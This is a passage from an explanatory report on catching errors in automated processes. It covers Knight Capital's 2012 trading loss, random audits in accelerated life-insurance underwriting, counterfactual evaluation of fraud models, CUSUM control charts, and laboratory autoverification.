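Suppliers already sell some of these responses. In Today's Machining World, one supplier says its power monitor can call up a fresh tool so that cutting continues, and that monitoring lets one person run nine machines. Fabricating & Metalworking describes a vibration sensor for lathes that lowers the spindle speed in steps until the vibration is acceptable. Both descriptions come from companies selling the equipment, so they are better evidence that the responses are available than that they work well. Somebody should also check how often the vibration sensor slows the lathe, since a lathe that runs slower each week probably needs repair.

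Combining responses often works better than using any one alone. Suppose the 500-part cell sets aside the first suspect part and halts only if the next part also triggers an alarm. On average, this leaves one good part per night for someone to inspect in the morning. If false alarms occur independently, two in a row will stop the cell on only about 0.2% of nights, whereas the simple rule stops it needlessly on 63%. When the fault is real and the monitor detects it each time, the cell makes one extra bad part, which the robot also sets aside.

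This works only if false alarms are unrelated to one another. A dirty sensor or a hard batch of metal can trigger an alarm on every part, and the cell then halts at the second alarm, which is reasonable because something does need attention. The rule is also unsuitable when one more cycle could wreck the machine or injure someone. A payments department could similarly hold each suspicious payment while the rest go through, and stop all payments if the number on hold rises quickly.

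### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its trading system had no automatic stop at the right point. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges, far too fast for anyone to approve each one. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

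In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. On July 27, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed that one server lacked the new code.

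On the morning of August 1, Knight received warnings before the market opened at 9:30, when no harm had yet been done. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them as they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. The router generated 4 million trades from 212 parent orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold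 about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where a position came from.

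Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. They understandably suspected the new code, but because the router was still connected to the market, their mistake increased the losses. If they had disconnected the router first, they could have tested their guess safely. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

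A simple comparison of the shares customers had ordered with the shares the router was buying would have revealed the error almost at once. Having a person approve the customers' orders that morning would not have helped. A clerk could easily have looked at all 212 and found nothing wrong, because the error arose after that point.

### The controls the Market Access Rule requires

American law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with the first parts from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and requires controls that act before an order reaches the market. Knight's main monitoring tool recorded positions only after the trades.

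One of these controls is a limit on credit or capital, for each customer and for the broker as a whole, with a system that blocks any order that would exceed it. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, a limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have halted the router after about 41 seconds, and at the same rate of loss Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. A limit of $2 million would have halted it within the first second, but would probably have stopped it on ordinary days too. Knight had the means to stop trading automatically at a limit, because it already shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups this way when they exceeded their loss limits.

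Brokers must also block orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Knight did have a price limit, which blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best available price. It did not apply to orders like these 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It also would not have stopped repeated orders at normal prices. Limits on volume and duplicates would have been more useful, but only if they checked orders as they left the router. Knight had checks in the systems that fed orders to the router, but no adequate checks between the router and the exchanges.

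The rule also requires a broker to review its controls regularly and its chief executive to certify them every year. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An earlier accident should have prompted that question. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks went on using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look more widely.

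Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had already given Knight a far stronger reason to install a working limit.

### The beverage plant

An automatic response can also do harm by starting something instead of stopping it. In March 2026, CNBC reported that an automated system at a beverage plant had treated unfamiliar holiday labels as an error and triggered excess production. This account comes from a news report, not an investigation with access to the company's records, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen or exactly what went wrong inside the system.

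If the report is right, the system detected something unusual, and the fault was partly in how it responded. Setting a few drinks aside for a person to check would have cost very little. The plant could also have limited how far production could exceed orders, much as a capital limit restricts a broker. Enforcing that limit would require counting the drinks without relying on their labels, because a system that does not recognise its own product might not count it either.

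## Measuring hidden errors with random audits

An insurer's software may misread one kind of medical record and approve hundreds of policies at the wrong price without triggering any automatic stop or limit. To learn how often this happens, the insurer has to pick approved cases at random and have someone examine them fully, even when nothing looks wrong. Because random selection gives every case a known chance of examination, errors turn up in the sample about as often as they occur overall, including kinds nobody anticipated.

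### How many cases to audit

Suppose a share p of the approved cases is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen case is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, (1 − p)ⁿ must fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an operator that handles 1,000 cases a day and audits 5% of them, this works out as follows:

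| True error rate | Audits needed | Days needed | Errors made in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1.2 | About 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 | About 60 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 | About 60 |

The last column stays the same because each error has a 5% chance of landing in the sample, whatever the error rate. The chance that 60 errors all miss the sample is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The number of errors that occur before the operator is likely to see one therefore depends on the share of cases audited. The error rate only affects how long that takes. On average, the audits intercept three of the 60 errors, and the other 57 go out. Auditing 20% of cases reduces the number of errors before a likely detection from 60 to about 14, but takes four times the work.

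If n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln(0.05) rounded. After 300 clean audits, the rate is probably below 1%, but after a single day's 50 clean audits, it could still be nearly 6%.

Finding one error shows that the error rate is above zero but gives little information about its size. If 500 audits find five errors, the best estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If 5,000 audits find 50 errors, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. An operator that has dropped routine review under Deming's rule needs this precision to tell whether the error rate is still below break-even.

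The number of audits matters more than the percentage. A small department that audits 5% of its 20 daily cases checks one case a day, so it needs 299 days to do what the larger operator does in six.

The auditors' own mistakes also distort the result, especially when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 1% and the auditors wrongly fault 1% of the correct cases, they will report a rate of about 2%. A second auditor should therefore check the cases the first marks as wrong.

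### Why targeted audits cannot give the overall rate

Many operators prefer to audit the cases that look risky. Suppose software approves 10,000 cases a month and a risk model flags 500 of them. If 10% of the flagged cases and 0.5% of the other 9,500 are wrong, there are 50 errors in the first group and about 48 in the second. Auditing the 500 flagged cases catches 50 errors, about ten times as many as auditing 500 random cases would.

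The targeted audit finds an error rate of 10% when the overall rate is about 1%, and it misses nearly half of the errors. If a software update doubles the error rate among unflagged cases, the process makes about 48 more errors a month, but the targeted audit still finds 10%. Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, exclude targeted audits for this reason when they estimate error rates in life insurance. Appeals are also a biased sample, since few people appeal against a mistake in their favour.

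An operator can run both kinds of audit if it keeps the results apart.

### Life insurance without the medical tests

American life insurers have randomly audited automated decisions for more than a decade. In full underwriting, an applicant takes a medical exam and gives samples for laboratory tests. The insurer then assigns a risk class, which sets the premium, or declines the application. Accelerated underwriting waives the exam and tests for applicants who seem healthy from other evidence, such as the application form, prescription history and driving record.

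The first accelerated underwriting programmes appeared in 2012. The research firm Celent cites a survey by Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), in which 82% of US life insurers had adopted the method. Accelerated underwriting is not always lights-out. Klein and Li surveyed 24 insurers for the Society of Actuaries, and 54% had a hybrid version in which an underwriter may also weigh medical records (*2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report*, 2023).

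Insurers cannot wait for death claims to judge whether the software's decisions were sound. One company in the survey had one claim from its accelerated policies in 2019, one in 2020 and six in 2021. By the time it had enough claims to judge the programme, it could have been selling wrongly priced policies for years.

Insurers use two kinds of random check. In a random holdout, an applicant who qualified to skip the tests takes them anyway, usually before the insurer makes an offer. In a post-issue audit, the insurer sells the policy first, then gets a statement from the customer's doctor or an electronic health record. An underwriter uses this to decide which class the customer should have been in.

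The German reinsurer Munich Re has collected the results of such checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 US programmes, with applications dating from 2013 to 2023. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* compares the two methods:

| | Random holdouts | Post-issue audits |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes supplying data | 16 | 18 |
| Cases where the check confirmed the risk class | 77% | 86% |
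| Implied excess mortality | 12% | 15% |

The last row gives mortality slippage, the extra mortality insurers should expect because accelerated underwriting put some people in the wrong risk class. This estimate is based on risk classes, and nobody has yet confirmed it against enough actual deaths.

### How a few serious errors outweigh many small ones

The post-issue audits agreed with the software more often but implied higher excess mortality. This can happen because some errors add far more excess mortality than others. The following example uses the average holdout results that 15 insurers reported for 2022 in Klein and Li's survey. The third column contains the survey's assumptions about how mortality in each group compares with what the insurer expected.

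| What full underwriting found | Share of holdouts | Assumed mortality | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better class than the software gave | 8% | 75% | −2.0 points |
| The same class | 71% | 100% | 0 |
| Slightly worse, by up to two classes | 13% | 125% | +3.3 points |
| Worse by more than two classes | 3% | 200% | +3.0 points |
| An undisclosed smoker | 3% | 200% | +3.0 points |
| Someone to decline or postpone | 2% | 600% | +10.0 points |
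| Total | 100% | | +17.3 points |

The 2% whom the insurer should have rejected or postponed account for more than half of the excess. A programme could make twice as many small misclassifications and still do less damage if it avoided these serious ones. An auditor who records only whether each decision was right or wrong would miss this difference in severity.

The total also depends heavily on the 600%, which Klein and Li chose from experience and judgement. At 300%, the excess would fall from about 17% to 11% with the same audit results. Hu and Pickett (2026), in *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates*, agree that missed declines are typically the largest part of slippage, but warn that insurers who treat such estimates as hard facts will misprice risk.

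According to Munich Re, its post-issue audits found more of the severe cases than its holdouts did. The holdouts found more differences of one or two classes and about nine times as many cases where the software was too strict, and those cases lower the average.

Klein and Li's averages for 2019 to 2022 are in the opposite order, with excess mortality measured at 15% by holdouts and 9% by post-issue audits. Only six to nine companies supplied audit results in any year, and not necessarily the ones that ran holdouts. Holdout results for 2022 ranged from −4% to 70% across companies. It is therefore unclear which method usually gives the higher figure, and an industry average is a poor guide to any one insurer's programme. In both data sets, though, post-issue audits confirmed the software's class more often than holdouts did.

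### Why the two methods see different errors

Part of the difference comes from the evidence. Insurance laboratories routinely test for cotinine, a by-product of nicotine, while a doctor may not know that a patient smokes. Seeman and Herzog, who work for Munich Re, report that 40% of more than 1,400 confirmed tobacco users in the data had not disclosed their habit. The rate of non-disclosure was 1.5 times as high in holdouts as in post-issue audits. Medical records are better at revealing old diagnoses or a history of substance abuse, which a single blood test may miss. They are also more complete for people who visit a doctor often, so an audit that relies on them can under-represent everyone else.

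Post-issue audits also have a different purpose. Underwriters usually use them to look for misrepresentation or other reasons to make a decision less favorable to the customer, so they will seldom report that a customer deserved a cheaper policy.

Being selected for a test can also change how applicants behave. Someone who has lied about smoking, for example, can avoid discovery by withdrawing. Seeman and Herzog cite a 2022 survey in which insurers reported that an average of 10% of applicants withdrew after selection for a holdout. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 applicants, 100 withdraw, and the tests show that it should decline 18 of the remaining 900. The measured rate is 2%. If the insurer would have declined none of the 100 who withdrew, the true rate is 1.8%, but if it would have declined half of them, the true rate is 6.8%. The insurer does not cover the applicants who withdraw,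 but it does cover similar applicants whom it did not select.

People also withdraw for innocent reasons. Klein and Li found that withdrawal rates averaged 13% among applicants eligible for accelerated underwriting and 15% among those who went through full underwriting, so a 10% rate is not suspicious by itself. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* suggests watching for unusually high dropout among holdouts, because the remaining sample may not be random. A post-issue audit avoids this problem because it requires nothing from the customer.

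Holdouts can also reduce the errors they measure. Applicants and sales agents tend to answer more truthfully when they know a test is possible, which insurers call the sentinel effect. An insurer that stops its holdouts because the results look good may therefore get less truthful answers.

Seeman and Herzog recommend using both methods. This makes sense, because neither a blood test nor a doctor's file is a complete record of someone's health.

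### What holdouts cost, and how insurers waste them

A holdout takes away the main benefits of accelerated underwriting, a quick decision and no blood test, from an applicant who qualified for them. The delay gives the applicant time to reconsider or accept a competitor's offer. Insurance advisers dislike holdouts because they may lose the customer. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* describes these drawbacks but gives no figure for the lost sales.

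In Canada, insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025. Munich Re advises insurers to aim for several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year instead of a fixed percentage. Seeman and Herzog suggest starting with a high share, sometimes every case during a pilot, and reducing it as confidence grows.

Among the US insurers in Klein and Li's survey, the average share of eligible applications held out fell from 8% in 2019 to 4% in 2022, mainly because one company made a large cut. Six of the 21 companies that answered expected to hold out none in 2022. One had paused its holdouts during the pandemic, when medical exams were hard to arrange, and resumed them in spring 2022.

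Munich Re most sharply criticises insurers that pay for holdouts and then do nothing with the results. Some have no way to analyse the findings or turn them into new rules. Their software keeps making the same mistakes, even though applicants gave blood and advisers lost sales because of the holdouts.

Other companies cannot analyse the results because their software never assigns a risk class to applications in the holdout. The insurer learns the correct answer but has no automated decision to compare it with. The remedy is to run every automated rule on every case, including holdouts, and record the decision.

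If the insurer selects holdouts from all incoming applications, the sample includes some that the software would have sent to an underwriter anyway. To measure the errors that get through, Munich Re recommends selecting only from applications that the software would have accepted.

Audit results can also justify automating more. After post-issue audits revealed a lot of undisclosed medical history, Munich Re asked underwriters to assess more than 800 files with and without electronic health records. The results suggest that adding the records could raise the share of accelerated decisions from 68% to 79% and identify the 4% of applicants to decline before the insurer offers them a policy. But an insurer that uses these records to make decisions can no longer rely on them to audit those decisions. If a record omits a diagnosis, both the software and the auditor miss it, much as a probe that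 moves along a worn machine axis can miss errors caused by the wear.

### When higher mortality is worth its price

An insurer that demands no excess mortality would have to keep testing everyone. In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, Hu and Kocisak (2026), of the reinsurer RGA, argue that it is better to ask whether the insurer gets enough in return for the excess mortality. Their answer depends on why the insurer waived the tests.

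If the aim was to sell more policies, the added mortality counts as the cost of a sales promotion. A programme that adds 10% to expected claims can be worthwhile if faster decisions bring in enough new business, but only while the policies remain profitable. Otherwise, each extra sale adds to the loss.

If the insurer would have sold the same policies anyway, its only gain is the money it saves on tests, which it should compare with the dollar cost of the added claims. In Hu and Kocisak's example, a 35-year-old non-smoker buys $250,000 of cover for 20 years and gets the best risk class when full underwriting would have put him in the standard one. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in present value, which could easily be less than the cost of the tests.

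The calculation changes when the software misses people whom the insurer would have declined. Suppose skipping the tests saves $100 per applicant, and 200 of every 1,000 applicants get too good a class at a cost of $69 each. The insurer saves $100,000 and loses $13,800. If each missed decline costs $6,000, the remaining $86,200 covers 14 of them, so the programme breaks even when about 1.4% of applicants are missed declines. (All of these figures except the $69 are invented.) An insurer that finds ten missed declines in 1,000 holdouts estimates the rate at 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The programme probably saves money, but 1,000 holdouts are too few to be sure, because the range extends above the break-even rate.

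Munich Re and RGA sell reinsurance and underwriting services to the companies they advise, and their articles promote some of these services. This commercial interest might affect which remedies they recommend, though their arithmetic does not depend on it. Klein and Li work for the consulting firm Milliman, which carried out its survey for the actuaries' professional body. Their results also show substantial excess mortality at many insurers.

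### Errors hidden by refusal

Holdouts and post-issue audits examine cases that the software accepted. Wrong refusals are harder to find because a refusal usually prevents the outcome that would reveal the error. Nobody learns whether a cardholder would have reported a blocked purchase as fraud, or whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a judge's earlier decisions determine which defendants' later behaviour anyone can observe.

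In *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, Dhama (2026) of Mastercard uses a hypothetical network to show how much information about fraud can be lost. Of its million payments, 10,000 are fraudulent. The network declines 4,000 of these, so nobody confirms that they were fraudulent. Banks never report another 2,000, reports on 1,500 arrive too late, and about 200 are labelled incorrectly. That leaves about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds. The measured fraud rate is therefore about 0.24%, when the true rate is 1%. Ten times as many payments would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

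The gap also damages the next version of the software. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, describes training a fraud model on one year's payments and using it to block suspicious ones. A year later, a new model built the same way did much worse. The first model had blocked much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from. People often suspect in such cases that criminals have adapted, but Manapat says this did not explain so large a drop. According to the abstract for another Stripe talk, on the PyData conference site, models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget" how to detect fraud.

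### Letting a random few through

Stripe's solution was to let a small random share of the suspicious payments go ahead and wait to see which were fraudulent. In Manapat's example, which uses invented numbers, the model scores 100,000 out of a million payments above 50, the level at which it would normally block them. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent.

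Each of the 5,000 payments had a 1 in 20 chance of getting through, so each represents 20 suspicious payments. The 4,000 frauds among them therefore represent about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through normally, for a total of about 90,000. The model catches 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, of the fraud.

The same sample also shows wrong refusals. Its other 1,000 payments were legitimate and represent 20,000 legitimate payments with scores above 50, so one in five payments that the model would block comes from an honest customer. Counting only completed payments would give 14,000 frauds among 905,000, a rate of about 1.5%, when the true rate is 9%.

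This technique is called inverse-probability weighting, because each observed case counts as one divided by its chance of being observed. It also works when the chances differ. Stripe let through more payments with scores near 50, where the model was least certain, and very few with scores near 100, which were almost certainly fraud. The table below splits Manapat's 100,000 suspicious payments into two invented groups:

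| Score | Payments | Share let through | Number let through | Frauds among them | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–80 | 50,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 1,550 | 20 | 31,000 |
| 81–100 | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 490 | 100 | 49,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 3,000 | 2,040 | | 80,000 |

Without weights, fraud would seem to make up 2,040 / 3,000, or 68%, of the suspicious payments. The weighted estimate recovers the true 80%, and the company lets through about half as many frauds as it would with a uniform 5%. An insurer needs the same weights if it holds out a larger share of its big policies than of its small ones.

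The method costs money because somebody bears the loss from every fraud that the company lets through. Manapat suggests giving the experiment a budget, such as $10,000 a month. Besides measuring the error rate, the company can use the same records to work out what would have happened if it had blocked only payments scoring above 62, or to compare any number of new models, without running a separate trial for each.

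The estimate becomes unstable when the chance of letting a payment through is very small. If the company lets through one payment in 10,000 at the highest scores, each of those payments counts as 10,000. Stripe calculated its results over a moving 90-day window, and the results jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window. A fraudster may also try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Manapat therefore recommends letting through or blocking a whole checkout session.

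Letting payments through also does not help if nobody reports the fraud afterwards. It repairs only the first of the four losses in Dhama's example. Dhama proposes estimating each payment's chance of getting through each stage, then weighting by all of these chances together. This requires every type of payment to have some chance of being observed. It also assumes that the recorded data explain why some payments were observed and others were not. That assumption fails if a bank declines payments because of alerts that the network cannot see. When a company selects payments at random itself, it knows the chance exactly and does not need the assumption for that stage.

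Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* reports that the company's system blocks under 0.05% of legitimate payments and reduces fraud by 38% on average. A customer who reads a false-positive rate like this should ask how the company knows which blocked payments were legitimate.

### Loans without a credit score

Lenders have long tried to avoid the cost of random approvals by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. Testing those guesses requires lending to some applicants who would normally be rejected. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), Kreditech, a German online lender later renamed Monedo, lent to 1,967 customers without scoring them, and they defaulted 1.7 times as often as the customers it had accepted in the normal way.

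*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used loans that Monedo approved at random to test nine ways of correcting a credit model for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Five ranked below simply ignoring those applicants. The best one, which the researchers had designed, cut the default rate from 23.9% to 22.1% among the loans that the model would accept.

The researchers had more success predicting how well a model would perform. Estimates based only on accepted customers missed the true default rate by about 3.6 percentage points, and a method that also used the rejected applications reduced the error to 1.3 points. So a lender that cannot afford many random approvals can still improve its estimates. But the researchers could identify the better methods only because Monedo had made some loans at random.

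Some refusals are too dangerous to reverse at random. For example, a health insurer should not approve random risky operations just to see what happens to the patients. It can still have a doctor fully examine a random sample of its refusals, as it would with holdouts. The doctor can find cases where the insurer broke its own rules or overlooked something in the file, but can't tell what would have happened to the patient after the operation.

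## Noticing when a process starts to drift

An audit gives the error rate for the period it covers, but the rate can change later. Automatic stops do little to catch a gradual change because they react to individual items that look wrong. If a machine begins to drill every hole slightly wider, each hole may still be within tolerance, and the operator can find the drift only by looking at many results together.

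### Control charts

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. To set one up, an operator measures the process while it is running well and calculates the average result and the standard deviation, which describes how widely results scatter around the average. The chart has a centre line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. The operator then measures a sample at regular intervals and looks for a cause whenever a result falls outside the limits.

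Even when a process is stable, 0.27% of its results fall by chance outside control limits set three standard deviations from the mean, if the results follow a normal distribution. That means one false alarm in about 370 samples, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistical software. The average run length is the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift.

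For example, a machining cell might drill 20 mm holes with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, which puts the control limits at 19.97 and 20.03 mm. If a new batch of drills makes the average hole 0.01 mm wider, the upper limit is only two standard deviations from the average, and 2.28% of holes exceed it. The alarm then takes an average of 1 / 0.0228, or about 44 samples. If the cell makes 500 parts a night and measures every tenth one, it makes about 440 parts, nearly a full night's output, in that time. One time in ten, the delay is more than 100 samples.

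### Adding up small deviations

The control chart is slow to detect small shifts because it tests each result separately. Ten holes in a row that are slightly too wide are good evidence of a shift, even if none is outside the limits. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds such deviations together.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the calculation. The operator first converts each measurement into y, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the target. A running sum C starts at zero, and after each sample its new value is

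C = max(0, previous C + y − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k pulls C back towards zero while the process is on target, but C tends to climb after an upward shift larger than k. A second sum detects downward shifts in the same way. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift the operator wants to detect. Of all CUSUM charts with the same rate of false alarms, the one with this k detects that shift soonest.

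With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine measurements after the change of drills might look like this:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter, mm | 20.012 | 20.004 | 20.019 | 20.008 | 20.015 | 20.001 | 20.017 | 20.013 | 20.009 |
| y | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

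The CUSUM raises an alarm at the ninth sample, although no hole came near the three-sigma limit of 20.03 mm. SigmaXL calculates an average of 10.38 samples for a one-sigma shift with these settings. The next table compares the average run lengths of four charts:

| Chart | Samples per false alarm | Samples to detect a 0.5σ shift | A 1σ shift | A 3σ shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, three-sigma limits | 370 | 155 | 44 | 2.0 |
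| Control chart, two-sigma limits | 22 | 14 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.2 |

With h = 5, the CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift four times as fast as the three-sigma chart and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect large shifts, which is why many plants use both charts.

Detecting shifts any faster means more false alarms. Lowering the CUSUM's h from 5 to 4 reveals a one-sigma shift two samples sooner but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. Two-sigma limits are faster still, but a cell that measures 50 parts a night would have more than two false alarms a night, compared with one every nine nights for the CUSUM with h = 5. As with tool monitors, people would probably soon stop responding to the alarms.

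Just after a repair or a software update, when a fault is especially likely, an operator can detect a shift sooner by starting the CUSUM at half its alarm threshold (h/2) instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift that is already present from 10.38 samples to 6.35, while false alarms rise only from one in 465 samples to one in 430. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* notes that CUSUM charts also suit changes that build up gradually.

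Both kinds of chart depend on the operator knowing how the healthy process behaves. If the machine was already drilling too wide when the operator calculated the average, the oversized holes will look normal on the chart.

### Laboratory results that no person reads

Hospital laboratories use a lights-out process called autoverification. Software sends a blood-test result straight to the doctor if it passes a set of rules, and holds it for a person to review if it doesn't.

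*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes four typical rules. The software holds results when the laboratory's regular quality control has raised an alarm that staff cannot clear. It also holds any result the analyser has flagged for a problem, such as a clot, bubbles or too little blood. A third rule holds results outside a set range, which this laboratory chose with hormone specialists after studying six years of its own patients' results. The last rule, called a delta check, holds a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous one.

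Such rules can release most results automatically. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* tested four versions on 47,887 samples for HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The versions automatically released between 78.8% and 83.7% of results. In the version that released the most, logical rules held back 14.15% of results, the delta check 1.09%, the range limits 0.87% and the analyser maker's own checking software 0.33%.

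Small choices in writing a rule can affect many patients. HbA1c is a percentage, so a laboratory can limit either the relative change or the change in percentage points. A limit of 8.5% on the relative change passed 98.8% of results, and a limit of half a percentage point passed 95.4%. A change from 10.0% to 10.6% passes the first test and fails the second, as happened with 1,618 patients in the study. Experienced staff confirmed that the results the software held back had broken at least one rule, but reviewing those results cannot reveal errors among the ones the software released.

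*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a laboratory where staff kept checking test results alongside the software during validation. The laboratory had set its limits for electrolytes, such as sodium, by widening the normal range by the allowable measurement error. Small changes in the electricity supply or the conductivity of the water sometimes altered results slightly without tripping the delta check, and the software went on approving them. Staff noticed the problem, and the laboratory narrowed the limits to the normal range. Few samples were affected, but nobody would have seen them if the laboratory had trusted the rules from the first day.

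Croatia's professional guidelines, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, advise laboratories to test every rule before the software may release anything, and to stop automatic release if any criterion fails.

Narrower limits still do not solve the problem of drift. Sodium is normally between 135 and 145 millimoles per litre. If an analyser begins to read 2 units too high, a patient whose true value is 140 gets a result of 142. That is well within the normal range and probably close to the patient's last result, so the software releases it, along with almost all the other wrong results from that day.

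### Using the patients as the control sample

Laboratories traditionally look for such shifts by running control samples with known values and plotting the results on control charts. But a laboratory may release hundreds of results between two control samples, as *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* notes. Control materials also behave somewhat differently from real blood, and suitable ones are hard to buy for some tests, according to *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program*.

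Patient-based quality control uses patients' results to detect drift. Hoffmann and Waid proposed the idea in 1965 as the "average of normals". Nobody knows what any one patient's sodium should be, but the average of many patients is fairly stable. If individual results have a standard deviation of 3 units, averages of 50 patients have a standard deviation of 3 / √50, or about 0.4. A shift of 2 units can't be detected from a single patient's result, but it is almost five standard deviations of the average, far outside a three-sigma limit.

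The method costs almost nothing because it uses results the laboratory already has, and it checks the process continuously. It suits autoverification particularly well because the software that releases each result can update the average at the same time. A laboratory can also track other quantities, such as the share of recent results that fail the delta check.

To compare such methods, researchers measure detection delay as the average number of patient results affected before an error is detected (ANPed). *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance*, which tested a version that uses AI, ran ten tests for each size of error and left out the longest delay before averaging. This makes the comparison less sensitive to outliers, but a laboratory manager should also ask for the longest delay, because it shows how many patients could be affected when detection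 is slow.

The main weakness of the method is that the patients change. If a clinic for people with kidney disease sends its samples every Tuesday morning, the average may move although the analyser is working perfectly. *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution* (2026) measured how much this matters for carbon dioxide in blood serum, which helps doctors judge the blood's acid balance. The researchers simulated an analyser that reads 12% too high or too low, then counted the results affected before the chart raised an alarm:

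| Limits | Patients affected at peak times | Patients affected off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| One set for the whole day | 109 | 429 |
| Separate sets for peak and off-peak | 236 | 143 |

The chart eventually detected every 12% error, but with a single set of limits it took four times as many patients off-peak as at peak times. It missed 10% to 15% of errors of 5% to 8% off-peak, and none at peak times. A likely reason is that the peak-time average was already closer to one of the limits, which would also make false alarms more common at those times.

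Separate limits make the delays more even, but they more than double the number of patients affected at peak times. If each fault stays within one period and more than about 70% of faults begin at peak times, a laboratory with these figures would have fewer affected patients on average with a single set of limits. It may still prefer separate limits, because they reduce the worst figure in the table from 429 to 236.

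### Wafers at risk

Chip makers can measure their products directly, but this takes time. They make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that usually travel in lots of 25 through hundreds of processing steps. Any machine along the way can scratch a wafer or drop particles on it. Inspecting every lot after every step would slow production and require many more inspection tools.

Semiconductor plants count the wafers at risk, meaning those a machine has processed since the last inspection of its work. If the next inspection finds a fault, all of those wafers may be bad. Each uninspected lot adds 25 wafers to the count. Plants set an inhibit limit, the most wafers a machine should process between inspections. A limit of 200, for example, allows eight lots.

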